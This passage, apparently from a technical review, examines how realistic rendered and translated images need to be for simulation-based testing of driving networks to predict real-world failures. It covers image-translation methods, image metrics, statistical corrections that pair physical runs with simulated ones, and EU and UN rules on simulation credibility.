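Matching pairs are hard to collect for a public road, because the simulator needs an accurate copy of it. CycleGAN learns from two unrelated collections of images instead. Each training step works as follows:

1. One translator, G, gives a rendered image s the style of a camera image, and a second translator, F, gives a camera image r the style of a rendered one.
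2. Two discriminators judge the results, one for each style.
3. F translates G(s) back, and G translates F(r) back.
4. The training program adjusts all four networks, using the adversarial losses and a penalty for any difference between the original images and the ones that made the round trip:

L(cycle) = mean of |F(G(s)) − s| + mean of |G(F(r)) − r|

This penalty, the cycle-consistency loss, limits how much information the translators discard, but it doesn't guarantee that objects stay in place. If G moves every lane marking ten pixels to the right and F moves it ten pixels back, the loss is zero. The discriminator may not detect the shift either, because the road still looks plausible. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a ten-pixel shift corresponds to 10 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres.

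Translation can also remove objects. If pedestrians are more common in the rendered images than in the camera images, the discriminator can use pedestrians to identify translated images, and G can avoid detection by removing them. G may still satisfy the cycle loss by leaving a faint pattern in the pixels from which F can reconstruct the pedestrians.

Engineers can reduce these errors by giving the translator the distance, surface direction, material and object class at every pixel, which the renderer calculates while drawing the image. The translator can then tell road from sky, and the discriminator can compare similar regions instead of whole images. A distance map contains no lane markings, because paint is almost flat, so engineers also need a map that separates paint from asphalt.

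### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes each photograph x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

The fraction a falls from 1 (no noise) towards 0 (only noise), and the network learns to estimate the noise at each stage. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by a text description or another image.

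In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of changing the scenery, season or time of day in images from the Udacity simulator. They also automatically checked whether each new image kept the shape of the road.

| Method | What the model redraws | What it preserves | Images rejected by the check | Time per image |
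|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | The whole image, following a command such as "change season to autumn" | Nothing exactly | 48% | 0.9 s |
| Inpainting | Everything outside the road | The road's pixels | Under 1% | 1.2 s |
| Inpainting with refinement | Everything outside the road, then the whole image from a half-noisy copy | Outlines, approximately | 12% | 2.2 s |

Inpainting is the safest method because the simulator supplies an exact mask of the road and the model doesn't change those pixels. It therefore can't make the asphalt more realistic, so it wouldn't remove a false alarm caused by the road's rendered texture. Refinement changes the road's texture, but like any method that repaints the surface a network relies on, it can also change the road's shape.

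Diffusion models also generate each frame separately, so a tree may change shape from one frame to the next. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained 27 CycleGANs to imitate the diffusion models' output, one for each combination of three methods and nine conditions. The CycleGANs are faster and more consistent, but they regenerate the whole frame, so the road is no longer preserved exactly in the closed loop, as it is with inpainting alone.

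### Which image scores track a network's behaviour?

Engineers often choose an image translator by scoring the images it produces. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) studied whether such scores reflect how driving networks behave (the experiment is summarised in Stocco's lecture slides). They translated simulated images with pix2pix and CycleGAN, using matching real images for comparison, and tested vehicle detection and lane-keeping networks offline. They correlated each image score with the networks' prediction error, confidence and attention (the parts of the image on which the output depended).

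Most of the scores compare one translated image with its real counterpart. They include mean squared error, structural similarity and a measure of texture similarity. All of them correlated weakly or negligibly with behaviour, and the two best reached no more than 0.30. For several scores, the correlation had the wrong sign, so images that scored better could go with worse agreement.

Three other scores describe whole sets of images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) runs both sets through an image-recognition network and compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

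FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero if both sets have the same average and covariance. The kernel inception distance (KID) compares the same kind of features without assuming that an average and a covariance describe them fully. The inception score measures whether images are recognisable and varied, without using real images. The table gives the range of each score's correlations with the three aspects of behaviour.

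| Score | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Inception score | 0.37–0.41 | 0.14–0.72 |
| FID | 0.21–0.32 | 0.64–0.86 |
| KID | 0.54–0.86 | 0.54–0.74 |

FID was the best score for lane keeping and the worst for vehicle detection, so a team that had validated it only on lane keeping would have been misled about vehicle detection. KID was more consistent. These scores give only one number per set of images, so a correlation needs many sets to be reliable. With six sets, a coefficient below 0.81 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. A score for a whole set also can't identify individual faulty images, such as one in which a pedestrian has disappeared.

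Lambertenghi and Stocco then designed a score for single images that considers only the object class relevant to the task. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel, marks the road or the vehicles in both images, and the score measures how well the two masks match. Its correlation with prediction error was 0.57 for vehicle detection and 0.42 for lane keeping. These correlations are higher than those of any general score for single images, but the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in error for vehicle detection and a sixth for lane keeping.

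Later results agree in part. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and Lilja (2024) compared the performance of detectors and a mapping network on real and neurally rendered images. They found that two metrics were strong indicators of the difference in performance: FID, and LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in a trained network. The LPIPS result contrasts with the weak correlations that Lambertenghi and Stocco found for single-image scores. This may be because neurally rendered images differ mainly in how degraded they are, whereas image translators make many kinds of errors, some of which matter only for one task.

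All of these results are about a network's outputs on fixed images, and none relates an image score to failures on a physical vehicle. The small indoor car's runs on the easy track showed that a low score does not always lead to a failure.

### Does the label still hold?

A translated image can look real and still make a test invalid. Suppose the simulated road bends right, but the translator draws it straight. The network steers straight, which is correct for the image it received, so the simulated car leaves the road and the test records a failure that the translator caused. A translator can also hide a failure, for example by redrawing a worn lane marking as a fresh one.

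Baresi and colleagues used the road-mask score, which runs from 0 to 1, to catch such errors, and discarded any image that scored below 0.9. They then showed people 108 pairs of original and altered images, half of which had passed the check, and asked whether the road was the same in both. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
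|---|---|---|
| **Passed the check** | 48 | 3 |
| **Failed the check** | 16 | 20 |

The check wrongly accepted 3 of the 87 pairs, which the paper reports as a rate of 3%. Only 23 of the pairs were invalid, so the check missed 13% of the invalid images. Because there were so few invalid pairs, the 95% confidence interval for this miss rate is wide, from about 3% to 34%. About 6% of the images the check accepted were invalid. It also rejected a quarter of the valid images, which wastes time but does less harm. The 21 pairs on which people disagreed were probably the hardest to judge, and leaving them out may make the check look more accurate than it is.

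The check also can't detect changes that don't affect the mask. If the segmentation network counts lane markings as road, a marking can disappear without affecting the score. Baresi and colleagues extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights for tests in CARLA, and required a score of at least 0.9 for each class. Scoring each class separately matters because a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 high covers only 0.6% of a 160-by-320-pixel image, so 99.4% of the labels would still match if the pedestrian vanished.

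But a mask can show that a traffic light is still there without showing whether it is still red. In the CARLA tests, the altered images led InterFuser, a network that uses three cameras and a lidar, to run 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. It had done neither with the original images. The translator could have caused the red-light violations by dimming or recolouring the lights, so testers need to check the lights' colour before attributing those violations to the network.

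Another approach is to test without a label. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes tools such as DeepRoad, which change the weather or road texture in an image and report an error if the network's output changes. This requires no correct steering angle, but it still depends on the translator leaving the road in place. The paper also notes that some diffusion methods replace only elements that should not affect the output, such as the background. This keeps the label valid, but engineers can then test only changes they have already judged irrelevant.

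### Failures found with translated images

Baresi and colleagues ran four steering networks in nine altered conditions with each of the three methods, a total of 108 closed-loop runs. They recorded 600 failures, including collisions and lane departures, compared with 31 in the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions. They grouped the altered conditions by their distance from the training images.

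| Method | Failures, familiar conditions | Failures, intermediate conditions | Failures, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 |

Instruction editing accounts for 411 of the 600 failures, but people rated its images as the least realistic, and the automatic check rejected almost half of them. Many of these failures may therefore be false alarms, so the higher count does not necessarily make instruction editing a better test. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that the less realistic images may mislead the networks.

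Some of the failures probably reflect real weaknesses. After the researchers retrained the networks on a mix of original and altered images, failures and other misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average. However, this improvement may have come simply from more varied training images, which often help a network, and every test was in simulation.

The miniature-car study measured driving more directly. It ran a network trained on camera images in the digital twin and recorded the car's average distance from the correct route. Translating the twin's images reduced that distance from 28.0 to 13.1 centimetres, so the images' appearance affected how the car drove. To show that the twin had become a better test, the researchers would also need the same network's error on the physical track. An error of about 13 centimetres there would mean that the translation had corrected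 the simulation, while one of 25 would mean that it had made the simulation too easy.

The same study chose the translator that gave the lowest route error in the twin. This criterion is sensible for producing training data, which was the study's purpose, but it would be risky for testing because it favours translators that hide failures. A better choice for testing is the translator whose results come closest to those of physical runs, including the runs that fail.

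Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, tested whether image translation hides faults. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer and their own translator, SAEVAE, on lane keeping and object detection. Translation reduced the difference in accuracy between synthetic and real images, and SAEVAE reduced it most. They report that the translated images did not reveal fewer faults. However, the "real" images for lane keeping came from another track in the Udacity simulator, so that part of the experiment tested translation from one set of rendered images to another and included no physical runs.

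### Neural rendering of recorded scenes

Neural rendering can supply images for new tests as well as for reconstructions of earlier failures. In one common form, a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network stores a colour c and a density σ for every point in the scene. To calculate one pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera and adds up the colours of points along it:

C = Σ Tᵢ × (1 − e^(−σᵢδᵢ)) × cᵢ

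Here δᵢ is the distance between neighbouring points and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past all the points in front. Training adjusts the stored colours and densities until the calculated images match the recorded ones.

The result preserves the layout and much of the texture of the recorded road, but is least reliable where the recordings provide little information. A car that drifts two metres from the recorded path may receive images with blurred kerbs or doubled lane markings, just when it is about to fail. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) also lists changing weather and light, and passing objects, as difficulties for this kind of model. It explains how to extract a solid surface from the model, so that a physics program can calculate collisions while the neural renderer supplies the images.

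Lindström and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of rendering flaws by training perception networks to tolerate them. The networks became more robust to rendered images, and some also improved on real ones. This is useful if the retrained network goes into the car, but engineers who retrain a network only for the simulator are no longer testing the one they will use. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the weights, image preparation and all other settings of its three test networks fixed.

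According to *DriveEnv-NeRF*, an earlier project trained a two-legged robot in a neurally rendered copy of a real place, and the robot's control network then worked in the real world without further training. This shows that the images were good enough for learning, but not that a robot which fails in the copy would also fail in the real place.

### Learned world models

A world model replaces the whole simulator with a network. It receives the recent camera images and the vehicle's commands, predicts the next image, and then uses that prediction as input for the one after:

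next image = M(previous images, commands)

Such a model can learn camera noise, lighting and other drivers' behaviour from ordinary recordings. But it may keep no separate record of where objects are, so a parked car can change shape or disappear while out of view. Small errors can also grow as the model builds on its own predictions. Testers have to judge from the generated images whether a collision happened, because no physics program calculates it.

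Baresi and colleagues argued in 2024 that world models were a poor choice for testing complete driving systems. Collisions and road departures are rare in the recordings they learn from, so the models have had little chance to learn what happens in such events. World models have improved quickly since then, so this judgement may be out of date, but Stocco still listed them as an open question in his September 2026 slides. Engineers could test a world model by giving it the opening images and all the commands from a physical run that ended in failure. If the model shows the car staying in its lane, it is unsuitable for predicting that type of failure.

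### Success rates in robot manipulation

Research on robot arms provides the most direct evidence that matching simulated images to real ones helps test results transfer. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot tasks. The paper tested control networks (policies) trained on real images and compared each one's success rate in simulation with its rate on a real robot.

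SIMPLER deals with the perception gap in two ways. "Visual Matching" places the simulated arm and objects in front of a photograph of the real scene and gives them textures taken from real images. "Variant Aggregation" keeps rendered backgrounds and averages the results over many backgrounds, lighting conditions and surface textures. With Visual Matching, simulated and real success rates correlated strongly, and the simulated results ranked the policies in the same order as the real results on all but one task. Variant Aggregation matched the real results less closely.

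That comparison works as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure its effect. Using the real scene's appearance was better than averaging over many unreal ones. This result fits the later robot experiment, in which simulated and real results agreed less as the rendered surfaces lost texture. But Visual Matching also changes the background, colours and lighting, so we can't attribute its advantage to texture alone. The study also found that some policies were more sensitive than others to visual differences, so a simulator that works well for one network may be inaccurate for another.

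*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) builds on SIMPLER and explains why no single correlation is enough. The Pearson correlation measures how closely success rates follow a straight line, but it can be unstable when the policies are about equally good. The Spearman correlation compares only their order. SIMPLER's own measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), takes into account how serious each wrong ordering is. For N policies with real success rates R, it is

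MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

where the maximum covers only those policies j that the simulator puts in the wrong order with policy i. If there are none, policy i contributes zero. The following invented results show the difference.

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Policy B | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Policy C | 55% | 40% | 60% |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.97 | 0.40 |
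| Spearman correlation | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | – | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Each simulator ranks one pair of policies in the wrong order, so their Spearman correlations are equal. Simulator 1 reverses B and C, which perform almost equally well on the real robot. Simulator 2 would lead a team to prefer A to B, although B succeeds more than twice as often. The example shows how one weak policy can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the simulator reverses the two best. SIMPLER's comparison includes such a policy, an early version of the RT-1 network that did poorly both in simulation and on the real robot.

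A simulator that ranks policies correctly can still be poor at detecting individual failures. Every policy has a lower success rate in Simulator 1 than on the real robot. Even if the rates matched, the simulated and real arms could fail in different trials. To show that failures transfer, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of matching trials, with each object in the same starting position.

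The method is also easier to apply to a robot arm than to a car. If the robot's camera stays still during a task, one photograph can serve as the background for the whole task. A car's view changes with every frame, so engineers would need a new background for every position the car might reach. Neural rendering is meant to solve this problem.

### Translating real images towards the simulator

Engineers can also translate in the opposite direction, by training the driving network on rendered images and installing a translator in the car that makes each camera image look rendered. The network then receives similar images in simulation and on the road, and the translator only has to remove noise and grain instead of generating them.

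The translator then becomes part of the system. If it erases a pedestrian on a real road, the car may hit that person, which is a real failure rather than an invalid test. Tests that send rendered images straight to the network can't find this failure because they skip the translator. Translation towards the simulator may therefore remove false alarms but add missed failures. Engineers would need to test the translator separately on real images.

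For offline tests, making real images look synthetic has a different advantage, which is that both images in a pair can show the same scene. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) made four synthetic sets from 90 real KITTI images. One set used neural style transfer with images from CARLA. Two used ControlNet, a diffusion method, guided by an outline map in one set and a distance map in the other. For the fourth, a model wrote a description of each scene and DALL-E 3 drew a new image from it. The researchers had to label the objects in those images by hand, because a written description doesn't fix their positions.

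### The cost of translation in a closed loop

In the Udacity experiments, the simulator paused while the translator worked, so slow translation made the tests longer without changing how the car drove. A run of 2,000 steps took 15.7 minutes without translation, 16.0 minutes with the CycleGANs, and between 53 and 77 minutes with the diffusion models. In CARLA, where each step needed three larger images, the run time rose from 16.6 minutes to 19.9 minutes with CycleGAN and to between 151 and 475 minutes with diffusion.

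These figures exclude preparation. The whole study took more than 1,000 hours of GPU computing, and each new condition needs its own CycleGAN, so teams that run many tests in a few conditions save the most.

A physical vehicle can't pause while it waits for an image. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test at 50 km/h, it would travel about 1.1 metres in the 82 milliseconds that CycleGAN took to translate CARLA's three images, and 30 metres in the 2.2 seconds needed for one refined diffusion image. That delay could cause failures even if the translated images were perfect.

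## What can simulated tests establish about the real system?

Suppose a network keeps a simulated car in its lane on a set of wet bends, and its engineers conclude that the real car will stay in its lane on wet bends too. Their conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Each simulated bend stands for a real one, with the same shape, markings, weather and traffic.
2. The network responds to the rendered images as it would to camera images of the same bend.
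3. The simulated car responds to the network's commands as the real car would.
4. The bends in the test set are typical of those the car will meet in use.

A difference in texture can invalidate the premise that the network responds to simulated images as it would to real ones. The network may steer differently because the rendered asphalt is too smooth, even if the road layout and the vehicle model are accurate. Texture can also make the simulated bend unrepresentative of the real one, for example if the simulator draws fresh paint where the real paint is worn.

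The premises don't have to hold exactly. A 2-centimetre difference in the car's path can change the test result if the car has only 1 centimetre to spare, but not if it has 50. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly argue in their mapping study that better images may leave a vehicle's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse a result near a braking threshold. They recommend tracing each discrepancy from the sensor data through the vehicle's behaviour to the test result.

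### Finding a fault, comparing versions and estimating a rate

How much the premises matter depends on the claim. The weakest claim is that the system has a fault. One simulated failure can reveal a fault, even if the test is unusual, and engineers can then look for the same failure in real images or physical runs. Realistic images may hardly matter if the fault is in planning. Most of Apollo's unsafe runs with the pedestrian dummy were planning failures, which a simulator can provoke without realistic road textures. However, no number of simulated passes can show that a system has no faults.

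A stronger claim is that one version of the system is safer than another. An inaccurate simulator can still rank two versions correctly if its errors affect both about equally. But image texture may affect them differently, especially if only one was trained on rendered images.

In tests of a small indoor car on the hard track, simulation clearly favoured the modular system over the end-to-end network. On the physical track, however, the network passed all five runs and the modular system failed four of eight. The physical difference is less certain, because chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the network about one time in ten. Even so, a team choosing between them based on the simulation would have rejected the system that did better on the real track.

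Comparing many versions also increases the risk that one will look better by luck. If 20 new versions are no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 64% (if the comparisons are independent). *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) therefore requires a statistical correction when testers compare several control policies.

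The strongest claim, that the system fails at a given rate in use, needs all four premises, including the one about typical conditions. Suppose half the tests are in fog, where the car fails 20% of the time, and half are in clear weather, where it fails 1% of the time. The test failure rate is 10.5%. If only 2% of real driving is in fog, the expected rate in use is about 1.4%. Engineers can make this adjustment only for conditions that they tested and whose frequency in use they know.

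Running more simulated tests doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.1%. If the real failure rate could be up to two percentage points higher, they can only say that the real rate is below 2.1%, and another million runs would barely improve that bound. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance* provides formulas for adjusting such bounds, but testers have to specify how large the sim-to-real difference could be.

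### When failures are rare

When failures are rare, most of the failures found in simulation can be false alarms, even if the simulator looks accurate on hard tests. In the Donkey Car experiment, the simulated car failed about 88% of the tests that the physical car failed, but also about 23% of the tests that the physical car passed. These rates come from deliberately corrupted images on a model car, so they only illustrate the problem.

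Suppose a simulator with these error rates runs 10,000 tests, of which 1% would fail on the real vehicle. It would detect 88 of the 100 real failures but also raise 2,277 false alarms, so under 4% of the simulated failures would also occur on the real vehicle. The table shows how this share changes with the true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Simulated failures that are real | Simulated passes that fail on the real vehicle |
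|---|---|---|
| 72%, as in the experiment | 91% | 29% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

In ordinary driving, the false-alarm rate would probably be much lower than 23%, because the same model cars never left the track when their images were uncorrupted. But if the true failure rate were 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% for more than half of the simulated failures to be real.

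If engineers know the simulator's error rates, they can try to correct for them:

true rate = (simulated failure rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of real failures found − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the simulated failure rate is 23.65%, so the formula gives a physical failure rate of (0.2365 − 0.23) / (0.88 − 0.23), or 1%. If the false-alarm rate is actually 22%, the estimate rises to 2.5%, and if it is 24%, the estimate is negative. The experiment had only 79 physical passes, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 15% to 33%, which is too wide to distinguish a physical failure rate of 1% from zero.

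### Correcting many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Engineers can often do better by running some tests both physically and in simulation, and using these pairs to correct the results of many other simulated tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, an established statistical method for making an average more precise. Their estimate of the real average is

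estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ

Here Fᵢ is the physical result of paired test i, Gᵢ is the simulated result of the same test, and G′ⱼ is the result of one of k further tests run only in simulation. The number β determines how strongly the simulated results adjust the physical average. The best value is

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(G, F) / Var(G)

where Cov(G, F) measures how the two kinds of result vary together and Var(G) is the variance of the simulated results.

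For example, suppose a real car averages 30 centimetres from the centre of its lane over 40 bends, and a simulated car averages 24 centimetres on the same bends. The simulated car averages 26 centimetres on 2,000 other bends, so the 40 bends were probably slightly easier than usual. If the simulated and physical results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, β is about 0.88. The estimate for the real car is then 30 + 0.88 × (26 − 24), or about 31.8 centimetres. The simulator's average error of 6 centimetres on the 40 bends doesn't distort the estimate, because the method uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

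The method also makes the estimate more precise. With the best β, its variance is the variance of the physical average multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. With very many simulated tests, this approaches 1 − ρ². In the example it is 0.21, so 40 physical runs are as informative as about 194 would be without simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only about 53.

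This calculation assumes that the paired tests and the simulated-only tests are independent random samples from the conditions of use. A team that drives the physical car only on bends that look dangerous breaks this assumption and has to correct for how it chose the tests. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method estimates averages, whereas safety often depends on the few worst cases.

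They tested it with the same driving policy on recorded drives and on neural-rendering reconstructions of those drives. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

| Situation | Paired drives | Simulated-only drives | Fall in variance, nearest vehicle | Fall in variance, lane position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
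| Curved roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | 74.3% |

For the nearest vehicle at intersections, the researchers would have needed 807 real drives to match the precision they achieved with 138 combined with simulation. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, so most of the remaining variance came from the limited number of simulated drives rather than from errors in the simulator. But a reconstruction of a recorded drive starts with the same vehicles in the same places, which probably explains much of the correlation. The result doesn't show that collisions or lane departures would recur in the simulator.

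The method helped much less with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 paired tests and 400 simulated-only tests. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. They then used some of the pairs to train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the variance fell by only 6%. They say that matching this precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests. They appear not to have counted the pairs used to train the model, since a 6% fall in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

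Control variates also help little with rare failures. For pass/fail results, the Donkey Car's table gives a correlation of 0.63, enough to remove up to 40% of the variance. With the same error rates and a true failure rate of 1%, the correlation drops to 0.15 and the maximum reduction to about 2%. At that rate, 40 physical runs would also have a 67% chance of containing no failures. The best β calculated from the pairs would then be zero, and so would the estimated failure rate, whatever happened in simulation. Continuous measurements, such as the distance to the edge of the lane, provide more information, but engineers then have to show how those measurements relate to failures.

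Prediction-powered inference corrects simulated results in a similar way. It was developed to combine a few measured results with many predictions from a machine-learning model. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robot arms in a method called SureSim, which treats the simulated result of each trial as a prediction of the real one. The basic form is

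estimate = average of the simulated-only results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If a robot succeeds in 60% of 40 real trials, 70% of the matching simulated trials and 72% of 1,000 other simulated trials, the estimated real success rate is 62%, which is 72% minus the 10-point gap between the matched trials. This is the control-variate formula with β equal to 1. The method also gives a confidence interval for the real success rate.

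The correction can make the estimate worse if there are too few simulated trials. In a comparison in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), SureSim had 30 pairs and 20 extra simulated samples but was less accurate than the plain average of 30 real samples. The researchers suggest that the small samples and their limited tuning may have put SureSim at a disadvantage. The formulas support the sample-size explanation. With these sample sizes, even a perfectly correlated simulator could reduce the variance by at most 40%. If β is fixed at 1 and simulated results vary as much as real ones, the correction would make the estimate less precise.

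The paired measurements also apply to a particular network, simulator and vehicle. If engineers retrain the network so that it depends more on texture, its simulated and real results may correlate less strongly. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest developing ways to identify which earlier comparisons remain valid after such a change and which need new measurements.

### What studies use as a reference

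Published studies rarely provide evidence for all four premises. Lambertenghi and colleagues selected their 235 studies from 4,195 publications in the Scopus research database. Of the 235 studies, 76% aim to reduce the sim-to-real gap and 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 61 use more than one type of measure.

Perception is a common subject, with 105 studies, of which 56 concern cameras, 23 lidar, 10 radar and the rest combinations of sensors. Many of these studies can check the premise about the network's response by running a perception network on both rendered and recorded images. These tests are offline, so they provide no evidence about the vehicle's response.

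The mapping also classifies the reference that each study used to evaluate its method.

| Content of the reference | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real scene, sensing and vehicle control | 55 |
| Real scene and sensing, no vehicle control | 49 |
| No reference for any of these | 40 |
| Everything simulated | 14 |
| Other combinations | 77 |

Of the 55 studies with a fully real reference, 50 included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and the other five used recordings. Even a physical experiment supports conclusions only about the conditions it covered. Of the 103 studies that proposed a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality without also measuring it, 15 had no substantive evaluation.

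These counts describe what researchers did but don't measure how well their methods worked. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies traced a difference in sensor data through to a changed test result. They call for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs and report all four combinations of pass and fail. Only seven of the 235 studies released a dataset, so existing work offers little material for such benchmarks.

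### What regulators require

Regulators accept simulated evidence if manufacturers can show that their simulation is credible for the purpose. In the EU, the rules for approving fully automated vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They apply to vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel along a fixed route or park themselves. The regulation lists five properties of a credible simulation:

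- **Capability:** what the simulation can do, and the associated risks.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces the target data.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the driving system and the conditions in which the system will operate.

Assessors consider how the manufacturer manages the simulation, the expertise of its staff, its description and analysis of the models, the origin of the data, and the evidence from verification, validation and uncertainty analysis. The manufacturer must keep every version of the simulation that produced data for certification and be able to trace the data to that version. It must also document how it validated the models and what level of error it accepted. The assessment then sets limits on how the manufacturer can use simulated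 results.

Neither image realism nor texture is named among these properties and factors, but both could still matter under accuracy and fitness for purpose. A manufacturer that uses rendered camera images to show that its car detects pedestrians should have to show that the detector responds to those images as it does to real ones. A manufacturer that uses simulation only to calculate braking distances would not need asphalt that looks realistic. Texture could also matter in one of the regulation's driving tests, which requires that the vehicle not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

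UN rules now cover fully automated driving too. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global regulations for such systems, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives Regulation 185's effective date as January 2027.

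The proposed Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and real-world tests and a documented argument that the system is safe, so simulation alone would not be enough. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft also required manufacturers to show that all three kinds of test were credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed shortly before the vote would make them document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In September 2026, the responsible working party was still discussing guidance on how to interpret the rules.

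Some assessments avoid the image problem by leaving perception out. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, allows idealised perception in its virtual-testing procedure, which also requires checks of the model and physical verification. They point out that the procedure supports only a limited assessment and does not show that perception is robust.

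### The case for simulation

Physical tests don't fully reproduce real driving either. A dummy on a motorised platform only approximates a pedestrian, and a closed track may not be typical of the roads where the car will drive. Physical tests are also slow. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 1% of the time in one situation, a team needs 299 independent runs without a failure. At about 25 runs a day, the pace of the earlier pedestrian experiment, these would take about 12 days, and the team might have to repeat them after retraining the network.

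Simulation also lets engineers test situations that are too rare to wait for on the road, or too dangerous because a failure could hurt other people. They can make a simulated child run out from behind a van a thousand times, with a slightly different delay each time. They can also repeat a failed test with only the lighting or the road surface changed, which is hard to do outdoors, although with a flaky simulator they need to run each condition several times.

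Even a simulator with many false alarms can help a team choose its physical tests. With the illustrative error rates and a true failure rate of 1%, about one in 27 simulated failures is real. A team that repeated 270 of them on a real vehicle would expect to find about ten real failures, compared with fewer than three in 270 tests chosen at random. It should still repeat some simulated passes on the vehicle, because 12 of every 100 real failures would pass in simulation.
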